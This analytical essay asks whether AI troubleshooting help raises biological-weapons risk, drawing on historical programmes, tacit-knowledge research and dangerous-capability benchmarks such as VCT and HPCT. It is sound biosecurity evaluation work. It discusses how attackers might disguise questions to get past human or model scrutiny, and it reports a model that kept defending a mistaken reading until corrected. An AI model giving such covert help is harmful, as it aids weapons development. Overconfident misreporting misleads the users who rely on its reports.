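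There are also reasons not to read too much into these numbers. Some of the original findings may have been wrong, and troubleshooting could not have fixed that, whereas someone copying a long-established technique knows that it works. The project also tried to stay close to the original methods to keep the comparison fair, but someone who only wanted a result could have switched to any method that gave it. On the other hand, the project's researchers were professionals who worked in proper laboratories and could ask for advice openly.

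Attempts often went wrong in this project, but problems with supplies, information and money ended more experiments than failures at the bench did. This also bears on the premise that hard projects fail mostly because attempts go wrong. Of the 143 experiments that the project did not complete, 117 stopped before any laboratory work began and 26 afterwards. The earlier losses came from missing information, rising costs, and materials that the authors would not share or that got held up in legal agreements. The team also dropped some workable experiments early to save money for others.

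### Where help comes from without a model

A researcher whose experiment fails usually asks somebody nearby. Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, where people learn by watching a more experienced colleague and later teach the next person. A mentor in the same lab can look at the bench, knows which machine runs hot, and can ask questions the researcher hadn't thought of.

Companies that sell laboratory equipment and materials also commonly run support lines, whose staff know how their products tend to fail. Strangers on online forums answer questions for free, although the answers vary in quality and may take days. Videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text, which may be why Active Site's novices rated YouTube so highly. A researcher with money can pay a commercial laboratory to do a difficult step instead of troubleshooting it.

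Secrecy limits some of these sources more than others. A mentor will want to know what the experiment is for and will notice if the answer makes no sense. A supplier knows who its customers are, and a hired laboratory sees the samples as well as the order. Olvera adds that an attacker who hired laboratories would still have to do the remaining steps, and that no legitimate laboratory would do the most dangerous work. Anyone can use videos and old forum threads, but these can't respond to a particular person's failure. So secrecy tends to cut an attacker off from people who could examine the problem, leaving mostly general information. A model that answers questions about a specific failed attempt could therefore add more for an attacker than for an honest researcher with good colleagues.

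Aum's behaviour fits this account. It avoided ordinary suppliers for fear of being traced, and only about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out its crimes. Many of the ordinary members who staffed its production facilities probably did not know what they were making, so they could not have noticed what was wrong with it. But secrecy did not cut the cult off completely. Danzig and colleagues suspect that the head of the biological programme got some of his material through a contact at his old university.

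However, attackers can disguise their questions. Most laboratory problems also come up in work unrelated to weapons, so someone who asks why a yeast culture keeps dying doesn't have to say what the yeast is for. A student or employee at a legitimate laboratory can ask colleagues such questions every day without arousing suspicion. Many of the trained people in Righetti's estimates work in such laboratories, so help may not be scarce for them.

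Disguising a problem can make the advice less useful, though, because a diagnosis depends on details, and the revealing ones may be the ones that matter. If a baker secretly uses gluten-free flour and asks a friend why the loaf collapsed, the friend may give good advice about wheat bread that doesn't help the baker. Experts can often tell which details are safe to leave out, but novices usually can't, so disguise should work best for people who need the least help. The same difficulty arises with a chatbot whose provider keeps records or refuses certain requests.

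I know of no study that measures how often human helpers see through disguised questions, so the size of this effect is a guess. Help seems scarcest for a novice working alone and easiest to find for a trained person with a job in the field. State programmes are somewhere in between, because they can hire experts but secrecy may keep those experts from talking to one another. At Stepnogorsk, the people who could help worked at a different institute.

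Honest researchers cannot count on help either. In the cancer project, the team was open about its purpose and still got no help from the original authors for nearly a third of the experiments. In terms of the teapot example, many legitimate beginners also start with a low chance of a correct diagnosis, which is one reason troubleshooting help from models is so useful for ordinary work.

### Organisation as the main obstacle

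Ben Ouagrham-Gormley instead concludes from this history that the main obstacles are building a team with the right mix of skills, making the stages of the work fit together, and adapting everything to local conditions over years. A team develops knowledge that no single member has, and much of it disappears if the team breaks up. Covert programmes usually begin with little relevant expertise, and organising themselves to avoid detection makes learning harder.

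Vogel holds a similar view. She cites case studies of commercial biotechnology in which innovations typically took 35 years to become useful, through decades of collaborative work. She also cites Benjamin Sims, a researcher at Los Alamos, who calls the skill of coordinating different technical groups "transactional knowledge." The 35-year figure is for developing new commercial products, so it is a poor guide to how long somebody would need to copy an old method. The point about coordination applies more widely.

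This view and the argument about failed attempts overlap more than they seem to. Adapting the process at Stepnogorsk took three years of experimenting and testing, much of which was presumably spent finding out why something did not work and what to change. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also recommends export controls partly because they force a covert programme to buy from several suppliers whose products may not work together. The programme then has to do more experiments, which expose the gaps in its knowledge. The supply problem thus becomes a troubleshooting problem, so a good troubleshooter would weaken the controls.

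The disagreement is about troubles that advice could not fix. A better diagnosis would not have made South Africa's director honest, brought back the scientists Iraq had replaced with loyalists, or given the American programme a higher priority. If most hard projects fail for reasons like these, the premise that they fail mostly because attempts go wrong is false for organisations, even though their attempts often go wrong.

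A person working alone has no team to manage, so the organisational view applies to them differently. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that no individual can have all the knowledge a weapon requires. The letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 are a partial counterexample. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent them, although he died before any trial. If that is right, one person succeeded, but he had years of experience and access to a professional laboratory, and would have had little need for a chatbot's help with troubleshooting. Aum's chemical attacks are a different kind of counterexample, because a badly run organisation still completed a hard project when its staff could follow a recipe.

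These cases provide limited evidence for predictions. A review published by H-Diplo/ISSF notes that detailed information on most programmes is scarce, especially for terrorist groups, so scholars mostly reconstruct events afterwards. People who tried something in a garage and quietly gave up are unlikely to appear in the record. Future biotechnology may also lower the barriers. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the book but doubts its optimism that the barriers will remain largely intact.

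None of the historical groups had a knowledgeable adviser who was always available, so their failures cannot show how much one would have helped. Outside help clearly mattered at Stepnogorsk, where the designers solved the problem by travelling to Kazakhstan and working beside the factory's staff. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes that as evidence that people have to pass on such knowledge in person, but the case does not show how much the designers could have done from Russia with a telephone and good photographs.

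## What can be diagnosed from a description or a photograph

The third premise is that a remote helper can both find a fault and explain the remedy, but doing one does not guarantee doing the other. For example, a piano teacher can hear over the telephone that a pupil's left hand comes in late, but the pupil still has to learn to play in time.

### Diagnosis as a procedure

A troubleshooter lists the possible causes, judges how likely each is, and picks the test that best separates them. The troubleshooter then changes one thing, tries again and revises the list.

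Suppose a school class tests leaves for starch. Iodine turns blue-black when it touches starch, so a leaf from a healthy plant should go dark when a pupil boils it, washes out the green colour and adds iodine. One pupil's leaf stays pale. The iodine may have gone off (cause A), the plant may have used up its starch in a dark cupboard (cause B), or the pupil may have boiled the leaf too briefly for the iodine to get in (cause C). From experience with many pale leaves, the teacher puts the chances at 50%, 30% and 20%.

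Assume that only one cause is at work and that correcting it always solves the problem. A pupil who corrects the causes in order of likelihood, repeating the experiment each time, needs one repeat if the cause is A, two if it is B and three if it is C. The average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 repeats.

The pupil could first run a control, which is a check whose correct result they already know. Bread contains starch, so a drop of good iodine should turn it dark. If the bread stays pale, the iodine is at fault, and one repeat with a fresh bottle will do. If the bread darkens, the pupil can rule out the iodine and try B, then C. The average falls to

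0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 repeats.

The control saves half a repeat on average, so it is worth running if it takes less effort than half a repeat. Putting a drop of iodine on a slice of bread takes almost none. A control that only showed whether the boiling was too short would save less, lowering the average only to 1.3 repeats, because the pupil would still have to sort out the two most likely causes by trial and error.

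Knowing how likely each cause is also helps, but less than the control does. A pupil who tried the three causes in random order would need two repeats on average instead of 1.7. Missing a cause entirely is a much bigger problem. If the pupil doesn't know that iodine goes off, half the time no amount of repeating will work. So a complete list of causes may be the most useful thing a model gives a novice, and it requires little information about the particular attempt.

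A doctoral student in psychology interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* used ChatGPT in this way when a faulty graphics card nearly made her cancel a day of sessions with volunteers. She asked for every possible cause, any workarounds, and the checks she could run herself before taking the machine to a specialist.

Computer scientists worked out the mathematics of this procedure for broken devices in the 1990s. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1995) treats the choice of what to do next as a decision under uncertainty. When some remedies take more time or money than others, the best order (under the assumptions above) is to divide the probability of each cause by the time or money needed to correct it, and start with the highest figure. If fresh iodine takes a week to arrive and a sunny windowsill takes a day, the pupil should try the windowsill first, although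 the iodine is more likely to be the cause. Breese and Heckerman (1996) extended the method to three kinds of action: observing the device, repairing a part to see if that helps, and changing the set-up to see what happens. A remote helper can choose among these, but someone in the room has to carry them out.

Sometimes the pupil can skip diagnosis. If all three remedies are easy, the pupil can open a new bottle, move the plant into the light and boil the leaf for longer, then test them together in a single repeat. This works badly when remedies are hard to carry out or interfere with one another, and it doesn't show the pupil what went wrong. Diagnosis is most useful when changing everything at once is impractical.

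### Know-how that conversation can convey

The pupil in this example can easily carry out any of the remedies. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Harry Collins, the sociologist who followed the laser builders, divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, which help to show when a remedy is easy to carry out.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that somebody else needs to hear it, a problem Collins calls "mismatched saliences" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. He says that much of what the laser builders knew was relational. Conversation can convey this knowledge if somebody raises the subject. A model can draw on what people have already explained in manuals and forum posts, and a user can ask it as many naive questions as they like without embarrassment. But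 some of this knowledge has never been written down, and Collins thinks that people usually get it by dealing with those who have it.

Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that a person has but can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins believes that people could in principle put this into words too. But a perfect description of balance would not keep a learner upright. A helper can identify the fault in conversation ("you are steering too late") and suggest an exercise, but the learner has to practise. Practising alone works best with immediate feedback, such as a singer gets from an electronic tuner. In the teapot example, an unsteady hand at the wheel was this kind of fault, and explaining it did little good.

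Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up by taking part in the group's life. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but they cannot judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. Laboratory workers use the same sort of judgement to decide whether a faint stain is a result or a smudge. Collins thinks that nobody will be able to put this kind of knowledge into words in the foreseeable future.

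AI models make collective knowledge harder to classify, because they learn from an enormous amount of writing by the groups that hold it. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that writing is not enough at the frontier of research, where scientists decide what to believe largely by talking to one another, often beside the apparatus. Models have no access to that talk. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper attacking their methods and asked if they would follow it up. They said no, partly because of the paper's style and because they had never heard of its author or the journal, reasons that are hard to turn into rules.

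This objection is weaker for established techniques. According to Collins and Thorne, as a science develops, people write down some of its tacit knowledge, but never all of it. They say scientists in molecular biology agree so thoroughly on procedures that machines could contribute valuably even to new research. Anyone copying an old laboratory method relies on the part of science that people have written about most. So Collins's work gives good reason to doubt a model's judgement of a new and disputed result, but much less reason to doubt its diagnosis of a routine failure.

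Collins also says that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks them. So a novice whose attempt has failed may not know whether they need a sentence of advice or a month of practice. If they need practice, they could keep asking a model for better explanations instead.

### The RAND argument and its critics

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, make the fullest case that words can convey most of what matters. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* points out that their definition of tacit knowledge implies that anything put into words stops being tacit. Brent and McKelvey divide a project into "elements of success" and argue that a model can describe them. An earlier version of their paper lists acquiring materials and performing technical procedures among these elements.

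One of Brent and McKelvey's two main pieces of evidence is the case of Breivik, who kept notes as he taught himself. Some of his notes were simple advice, such as not to start a long procedure when tired or about to need a meal. This is relational tacit knowledge, which is easy to put into words but rarely printed. The other is a set of 2024 conversations with three models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Brent and McKelvey report that these models gave accurate guidance for a demanding piece of laboratory work with a virus, but the conversations do not show that a novice could have followed it at a bench.

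*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) offers some support from outside biosecurity. It argues that models can learn from experts' decisions, find patterns the experts cannot explain, and turn them into steps for novices. This would partly solve the problem of mismatched saliences, because the expert would not have to realise what the novice needs. But the method depends on having experts' decisions to learn from, and decisions are easier to write down as steps than hand movements are.

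Olvera's main example on the other side is hand movement. She reports that students sometimes need 50 or more tries to use a pipette correctly, which is a precise eye dropper for small amounts of liquid. Written instructions may say to do it gently, but how gently depends on the liquid, the volume and the tool. Experienced people adjust their thumb pressure much as a guitarist does on a string. A novice with the same instructions can ruin the sample without knowing why.

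A remote helper could solve one of the two problems in that last sentence. It can suggest that rough handling ruined the sample, which might save the novice from spending weeks replacing materials that were fine, but the novice would still need to learn a lighter touch. The reader with laboratory experience who commented on Olvera's essay thinks she exaggerates even that difficulty. In their view, most solutions can be handled with only ordinary coordination and an understanding of the pipette, and first-year chemistry courses already teach some of the pitfalls she lists, such as a bubble that spoils a measurement.

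The dispute is largely about how many steps need a practised hand and how long the practice takes. Breivik's case does not settle it, although Brent and McKelvey say that his work was far more complex than the handling of cells and DNA needed for work with animal viruses. A complex task may need little manual skill, as with assembling a large wardrobe, while a single step, such as playing one good note on a violin, can take months to learn. His project was also mostly chemistry, where Danzig thought that trained people could follow the recipe. And because the case was chosen for his success, it cannot show how many similar people fail.

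Active Site found no clear overall gain on the core tasks in its trial, but it found signs of modest help on tasks that involve tacit knowledge, which suggests that neither side is entirely right.

### What a remote helper misses

Suppose the pupil with the pale leaf sends the teacher a photograph. All three possible causes make a leaf pale, so the teacher's odds stay at 50, 30 and 20 percent. A photograph helps only if the possible causes would look different in it. For example, a photograph of a loaf burnt on one side is almost enough for a diagnosis, because it suggests an uneven oven.

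Some signs of a problem don't show in a photograph. Olvera describes laboratory workers who notice the faint smell of a contaminated sample before anything looks wrong under a microscope, and equipment that runs slightly warm when the weather changes. A novice may not notice either sign, let alone report it.

A photograph also doesn't show what happened earlier, such as the plant spending the weekend in a cupboard. The pupil may not mention the cupboard, because it seems to have nothing to do with iodine. Collins described this mismatch, but here the novice is the one who doesn't know what the other person needs to hear. A good helper asks where the plant has been since Friday. A model can do this in a conversation, if it asks the right question before offering an answer.

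Benchmarks are a poor test of whether a model can diagnose a problem from a novice's description or photograph. An expert who writes a question around a photograph has already chosen a useful picture and supplied the relevant details. A high score on image questions therefore shows that a model can reason from good evidence, which a novice may not provide.

A model may give too little weight to the decisive detail even when the user supplies it. Collins and Thorne describe "overshadowing", in which a standard answer is so dominant in the written record that models repeat it even after a small change to the question has made it nonsensical. In troubleshooting, a model might blame old iodine because most people do, even after the pupil has reported that the bread turned black. One of their examples is an altered version of a famous puzzle about prizes behind doors, which ChatGPT failed in 2023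 but models solved about a year later. They attribute the improvement to people having written about the altered puzzle, not to better reasoning. Puzzles are only indirect evidence about laboratory faults, but a user with an unusual problem has some reason to distrust a familiar answer.

Mistakes in reading the evidence make a control less useful. If the pupil, or a model looking at the pupil's photograph, misreads the bread test one time in five, the average number of repeats rises from 1.2 to 1.5, assuming the pupil goes back to the remaining causes when a remedy fails. The control now saves only 0.2 repeats on average, so a moderately demanding one is no longer worth running.

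A wrong diagnosis also wastes an attempt, and some attempts are much harder to replace than others. A neuroscience student interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* spends months training each rat before an operation that can take eight hours or more. He avoids relying on AI for these operations because one mistake could lose him both the rat and the time. A nuclear fusion scientist said that a measurement might allow only ten opportunities, with no way to recover a wasted one.

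A colleague of the fusion scientist complained that ChatGPT sounds certain even when it is wrong. This is a serious fault in a troubleshooter, because users who don't know how uncertain a diagnosis is can't tell whether a control is worth running. These are the views of 12 scientists who were probably more open to AI than most and had colleagues to ask. A person with nobody else to ask might reasonably accept worse advice.

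### Live video and camera glasses

Video could show a helper some of what a photograph leaves out, including the order of a person's steps and how they held their tools. Romero-Severson and colleagues expected this kind of help to suit untrained people, so while designing their study at Los Alamos they first gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could watch, listen and speak. Volunteers found it distracting, partly because it interrupted them with questions, and some had trouble placing the camera to get a good view of their work. Most ended up relying on the text.

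Even with a camera, the model also told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, and it did this so often that the researchers named the mistake the "red-button" problem. Switching to a text model for the study itself seemed to solve the problem, but the model's long answers slowed people down. The researchers still think video and voice will probably be essential to the kind of laboratory assistant that would help low-skilled people most. The problem arose with an early interface, so it is weak evidence about what the best current models can do.

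Laboratory conditions can also make it hard to describe or photograph a problem. Several of the scientists in *Beyond the Desk* worked in gloves, or in rooms that banned phones because of contamination, and one carried laminated paper instructions that she could spray clean. The neuroscience student kept phones out of his experiment room because their signals might disturb his recordings. Camera glasses would leave a person's hands free, but they would not solve the problems of contamination and interference. An improvised laboratory would have no rules against phones, though typing in gloves would be just as hard.

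Several groups have now built such glasses. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system from a team led by Le Cong at Stanford and Mengdi Wang at Princeton. A small camera films the wearer's hands, and the display flashes a warning if they reach for the wrong tube. This is closer to giving instructions than to troubleshooting, since nothing has failed yet. But the team also wants the system to work out why experiments fail, and a recording of the whole attempt would help with that.

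According to a summary by Scripps AI Enablement, one version of the LabOS model detects errors with more than 90% accuracy on data held back from its training, and outperforms GPT-5 and other general models from 2025. Even at that accuracy, many of its warnings may be false in practice. Suppose one action in 20 is a mistake, and the system correctly judges 90% of mistakes and 90% of correct actions. Over 200 actions, it would catch nine of the ten mistakes but also object to 19 of the 190 correct actions. About two in three warnings would be false, and novices are the least able to tell which ones to ignore.

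Researchers have also worn the LabOS glasses during stem-cell projects in a working laboratory, where the system pointed out lapses in sterile technique and wrong incubation times. This shows that it can follow real work, but testing whether it makes novices perform like experts would require novices and a comparison group without the glasses. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) presents a similar system, APEX, which uses mixed-reality goggles. Two of the people who developed its method carried out all the experiments, so it is also weak evidence about beginners.

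*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a paper on smart glasses, describes what a useful assistant for practical work would have to do. It should keep track of progress through interruptions and tell an acceptable variation from a real mistake, a judgement similar to the one Collins thought no machine could take over from the master baker. It should also help before an error affects later steps, as with the teapot that cracks in the final firing because of a mistake in the clay.

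Better cameras would still not transmit touch. The fusion scientists in *Beyond the Desk* handle delicate fuel capsules partly by feel, and the paper expresses doubt, in a footnote on tacit knowledge, that video could teach a model what they sense. *From Seeing to Acting* recommends that an assistant hand control to a human expert when it is very uncertain. That advice would be of little use to someone working in secret.

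## How well models answer troubleshooting questions

Most of the evidence for the fourth premise, that AI models troubleshoot well, comes from benchmarks. The best models now beat every specialist on some of these tests, but on one they only match the middle of the group. Part of the difference comes from how the testers wrote the questions, marked the answers and chose the people for comparison.

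### Question formats

ProtocolQA has the simplest format. It is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology benchmarks from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question is based on a published protocol with a serious error added, describes the result of following the faulty version, and offers several possible corrections.

An invented question in the same style is based on the starch test taught in schools. Pupils follow instructions to pick a leaf from a sunny windowsill, dip it in boiling water, rinse it and add iodine. The leaf turns a murky brown, with no visible blue-black. Should the class buy fresh iodine, soak the leaf in warm alcohol before adding the iodine, use a plant from a shadier spot, or rinse the leaf for longer? The correct answer is to soak the leaf in warm alcohol, which removes the green colour, because the instructions left out that step.

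Guessing gets a quarter of such questions right, so OpenAI removed the options from 108 ProtocolQA questions and asks for a short written answer. The model then has to suggest the alcohol without seeing it listed, as it would when helping a real user.

In a third format, the model is given four to ten statements and has to pick all the true ones. For the murky leaf, the statements might be that the green colour could be hiding the result, that a drop of iodine on bread would show whether the iodine works, that a night in the dark would make the colour clearer, and that warm alcohol would help. Only the third is false, and a model that picks just two of the three true statements scores zero. Guessing succeeds about one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,000 with ten.

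### Virology tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) uses this all-or-nothing format. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, built the test. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover practical virology and focus on troubleshooting. Virologists who had doctorates or were working towards one wrote the questions and reviewed each other's work. They left out openly hazardous material and general molecular biology.

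SecureBio gave the questions to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, that the virologists answered questions in their own specialisms and could use the internet. By June 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, had reached 43.8% and outscored 94% of the virologists.

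In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, more than any of the specialists. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 55.8% in the company's own test and 57.8% in SecureBio's, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). SecureBio's test used an earlier version of the model and left out the questions it refused to answer.

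SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's VCT score a margin of 0.3 points either way, which reflects how much the score varied over at least ten runs through the same questions. If those 322 questions are a sample of all the questions virologists might have written, the uncertainty is closer to three points, so a small lead on VCT is weak evidence that one model would be better at troubleshooting than another.

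SecureBio based two text-only companion tests on VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory, so it is the closest of the three to everyday research. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on it. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with a few human pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, and GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. GPT-5.5 beat all the specialists who took either test, as earlier OpenAI models had done.

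Scores on HPCT seem to have stopped rising for now. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came between GPT-5.5 and Astra, scored 66.5%, and Astra scored 65.9%. The remaining third of the questions may be too hard for current models, or some may have disputed answers. Ho and Berg note that VCT's questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on.

### Tests of general laboratory work

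OpenAI tests its models on VCT and three sets of its own, because it suspects that learning laboratory skills, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting", is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to cause severe harm.

One set is the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience answer the questions. It now gives 54% as the 80th-percentile scientist's score. In earlier system cards, it called 54% the consensus score and gave 42% as the median scientist's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, close to that median.

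OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, Casagrande's company, wrote the second set, which has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Answering the troubleshooting questions depends on having tried the procedure. Answering the tacit knowledge questions would mean knowing people in the field or tracking down whoever wrote the relevant papers. Neither company has published the set, so the questions are unlikely to be in models' training data. Astra scored 63.3%, compared with 80% for the experts' most common answers.

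TroubleshootingBench, the third set, is meant to combine unpublished material with open-ended answers. Scientists wrote down protocols that they had personally used, and if a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several of its steps substantially. For each protocol, they invented three realistic mistakes and described the failures that would follow. Other experts reviewed the set, which has 52 protocols and 156 questions. Twelve further scientists took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%, compared with 48.4% for Astra.

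AISI writes and keeps its own questions, which ask for open-ended answers to problems that commonly arise in experiments. The best model first outscored the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model AISI tested did. The most advanced models scored almost 90% higher than the experts in relative terms, which works out to roughly 83% in biology, where the experts got 44%.

AISI's image questions come closer to what a novice would send. They pair a photograph with text that imitates a beginner asking for help, for example with contamination or reading test equipment. On the three tasks, the experts scored 42%, 48% and 64%. Models scored far lower until mid-2025, when some did better than the experts for the first time.

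| Test | Format | Human score | Recent model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 questions, some with images; pick all true statements | 22.1% on average | GPT-5.5 52.0%; GPT-6 Astra 55.8% |
| MBCT | Text only; modelled on VCT | All specialists below GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 56.2% |
| HPCT | Text only; modelled on VCT | All specialists below GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 64.7%; GPT-6 Astra 65.9% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short answers | Median 42%; 80th percentile 54% | GPT-6 Astra 41.4% |
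| OpenAI's tacit knowledge and troubleshooting set | 60 questions, four options each | Consensus 80% | GPT-6 Astra 63.3% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short answers | 80th percentile 36.4% | GPT-6 Astra 48.4% |
| AISI's text questions | Open-ended | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Best models of 2025 about 83% in biology |
| AISI's image questions | Three tasks with photographs | 42%, 48% and 64% | Models ahead of experts since mid-2025 |

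The Astra figures in the table come from OpenAI's tests, except for HPCT, which SecureBio ran. OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers.

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is harder to compare with other models. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) treats it as able to give significant help to somebody with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but describes the evidence mostly in words. The summary for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 says that it scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests related to this danger, but doesn't name the tests or give the scores. This suggests that the two models are about equally good at whatever the tests cover, but it doesn't allow a comparison with Astra.

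### The human scores

A claim that a model "beats experts" can mean several things. OpenAI compares Astra with the 80th-percentile expert on three of its tests and, on the fourth, with a consensus made up of the most common expert answer to each question. The consensus is a higher bar than the average expert. If five experts each answer 60% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, their most common answer is right at least 68% of the time, so a model could score higher than each of them and still score below the consensus.

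The small number of people tested also makes these comparisons less reliable. The 80th percentile of 12 scientists is roughly the third-best score, and a different dozen might have produced quite a different figure. SecureBio often gives each specialist only part of a test. On a separate benchmark of very rare biological knowledge, one specialist who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered only two questions.

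VCT's scoring also exaggerates the gap between models and people. Suppose, for simplicity, that every question has six statements and that a person judges each one independently. Somebody who judges 78% of statements correctly gets all six right about 22% of the time, which is the virologists' average, while somebody who judges 91% correctly does so about 56% of the time, which is roughly Astra's score. So a fairly modest improvement on each statement could make the total score two and a half times as high. The improvement is still real, but scores of 22% and 56% make the virologists seem lost most of the time, which they probably weren't.

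Images do not seem to explain the low human score. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another language model, reports that experts got 21.1% on VCT's text-only questions, much the same as on the whole test. (It counts 279 questions in the full test, so it may use a revised version.) The choice of questions probably explains more, because the question writers aimed for problems that nobody could solve with a web search, which excludes the many ordinary failures that any competent colleague would recognise at once. Specialists might do far better on a random sample of one laboratory's problems from last month, and so might the models.

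Somebody who knew the answer wrote each VCT question, and a researcher with good contacts can look for that person. Comparing a model with the average virologist therefore overstates how well it could replace a professional network. For somebody working in secret, the same comparison may understate how much the model helps, because they probably have no virologist to ask.

### Refusals and marking

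Developers train models to refuse some questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. Testers can count a refusal as wrong, leave it out, or count it as right. OpenAI publishes scores for the first and third methods, and readers can calculate the second score from them if each refusal adds one correct answer to the third.

| Test (GPT-6 Astra) | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as right |
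|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

On the tacit-knowledge set, whether Astra scores above or below the experts' 80% depends on how refusals are counted. The set has 60 questions, so the percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, six wrong ones and 16 refusals. OpenAI uses the highest figure as a deliberately cautious upper limit on what the model can do. It attributes most of the large jump in some of these adjusted scores to Astra's greater tendency to refuse, and little to greater ability in biology.

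Leaving refusals out can also skew scores, because a model may refuse a particular kind of question. Claude Opus 4, from 2025, scored higher than GPT-5.5 on HPCT by this method, but it refused more than 90% of the questions. Its score is based on the few it answered, which may have been the easy ones. GPT-5.4, which also scored higher than GPT-5.5, refused 35%. SecureBio marks such results on its charts and treats them with suspicion.

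It can be hard to say what counts as a refusal. In SecureBio's computer-based tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to help but still submitted a partly correct answer, and scoring such responses requires a judgment call.

Open-ended answers are also difficult to mark, because the marker has to judge whether a written diagnosis matches the expert's. AISI uses a panel of language models for this, and says that checking the quality of their marking remains a significant focus of its work. Marking errors can shift the comparison in either direction. Suppose a model gets 60% of answers right and the experts get 30% right, but the marker accepts a fifth of the wrong answers and rejects a twentieth of the right ones. The reported scores would be 65% and 42.5%, so the model would appear to score about one and a half times as high as the experts instead of twice as high. But a marker that mistakes fluent,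 thorough prose for a correct diagnosis would favour the models, which write that way whether or not they are right.

According to Ho and Berg, OpenAI revised the automatic marker for one of its open-ended tests several times after feedback from experts. VCT avoids this problem because its answers are lists of ticked statements, which can be marked without judgement.

### Clues in the question

The benchmarks differ from real troubleshooting mainly because their questions include the mistake. In ProtocolQA, the mistake is in the instructions, so a careful reader can find it. TroubleshootingBench uses protocols that are not on the internet, so a model can't simply recall the correct version, but its questions still include what the imaginary scientist did wrong.

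A real beginner may leave out the decisive detail, like the pupil who didn't mention the dark cupboard. An expert turning that case into a test question would have to include the cupboard, because otherwise the question would have no definite answer.

AISI's image questions reduce this gap by imitating how a novice would write, although specialists still decide what the novice mentions. A harder test would give a model the pupil's own account, leave out the cupboard, and score the model on whether it asked the question that would reveal it. None of the tests above does this. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models often did worse than the models alone, as one would expect if much of the difficulty lies in asking the question and using the answer.

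Scoring a single reply also makes it hard to judge how much a model would help a user, who can ask again after a wrong diagnosis. If a model finds the right cause 55% of the time and a second request has the same independent chance, two requests would find it about 80% of the time. If the model misses the same 45% of problems every time, a second request does not help. An average over ten runs would be about the same in both cases. Casagrande's team got uneven answers to repeated questions in 2023, which suggested that each answer depended a good deal on luck.

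When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, three of its scientists, with 36 years of combined laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours in conversation with the model. One gave it a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that largely matched those researchers had since done but not yet published. It also correctly interpreted two figures from that unpublished work. Interpreting a result it could not have seen before is close to troubleshooting, and this is some of the better evidence that the models' skill is more than recall.

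In the same conversations, the model misinterpreted a published paper, kept justifying the mistake under further questioning, and corrected it only when the scientist pointed out the error. Single replies could not have shown this failure. A specialist loses a few minutes to such a mistake, but a novice who can't identify it may keep asking and become more convinced each time. The model did acknowledge gaps in its knowledge more readily than earlier models, at one point declining to name papers because it might invent them, so a user would get at least some warning.

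### What a high score is worth

Ho and Berg ask how much any of these results reveals about real danger. They reviewed eight AI companies' tests for biological risk and found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They consider VCT by far the most informative of the common benchmarks because it aims to test practical know-how. They were less impressed by ProtocolQA because its artificial errors may not resemble the mistakes people make, and because anyone following a published protocol already has the correct version.

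Their main argument is that a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. A model that does badly on VCT would probably be little help at the bench, but one that does well might be a great help or might just be good at written questions. As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model would be really useful to a novice with a failed experiment. Suppose also that a useful model has a 95% chance of a high score and a useless one a 50% chance. A low score should cut the observer's confidence to 9%, while a high score should raise it only to 66%.

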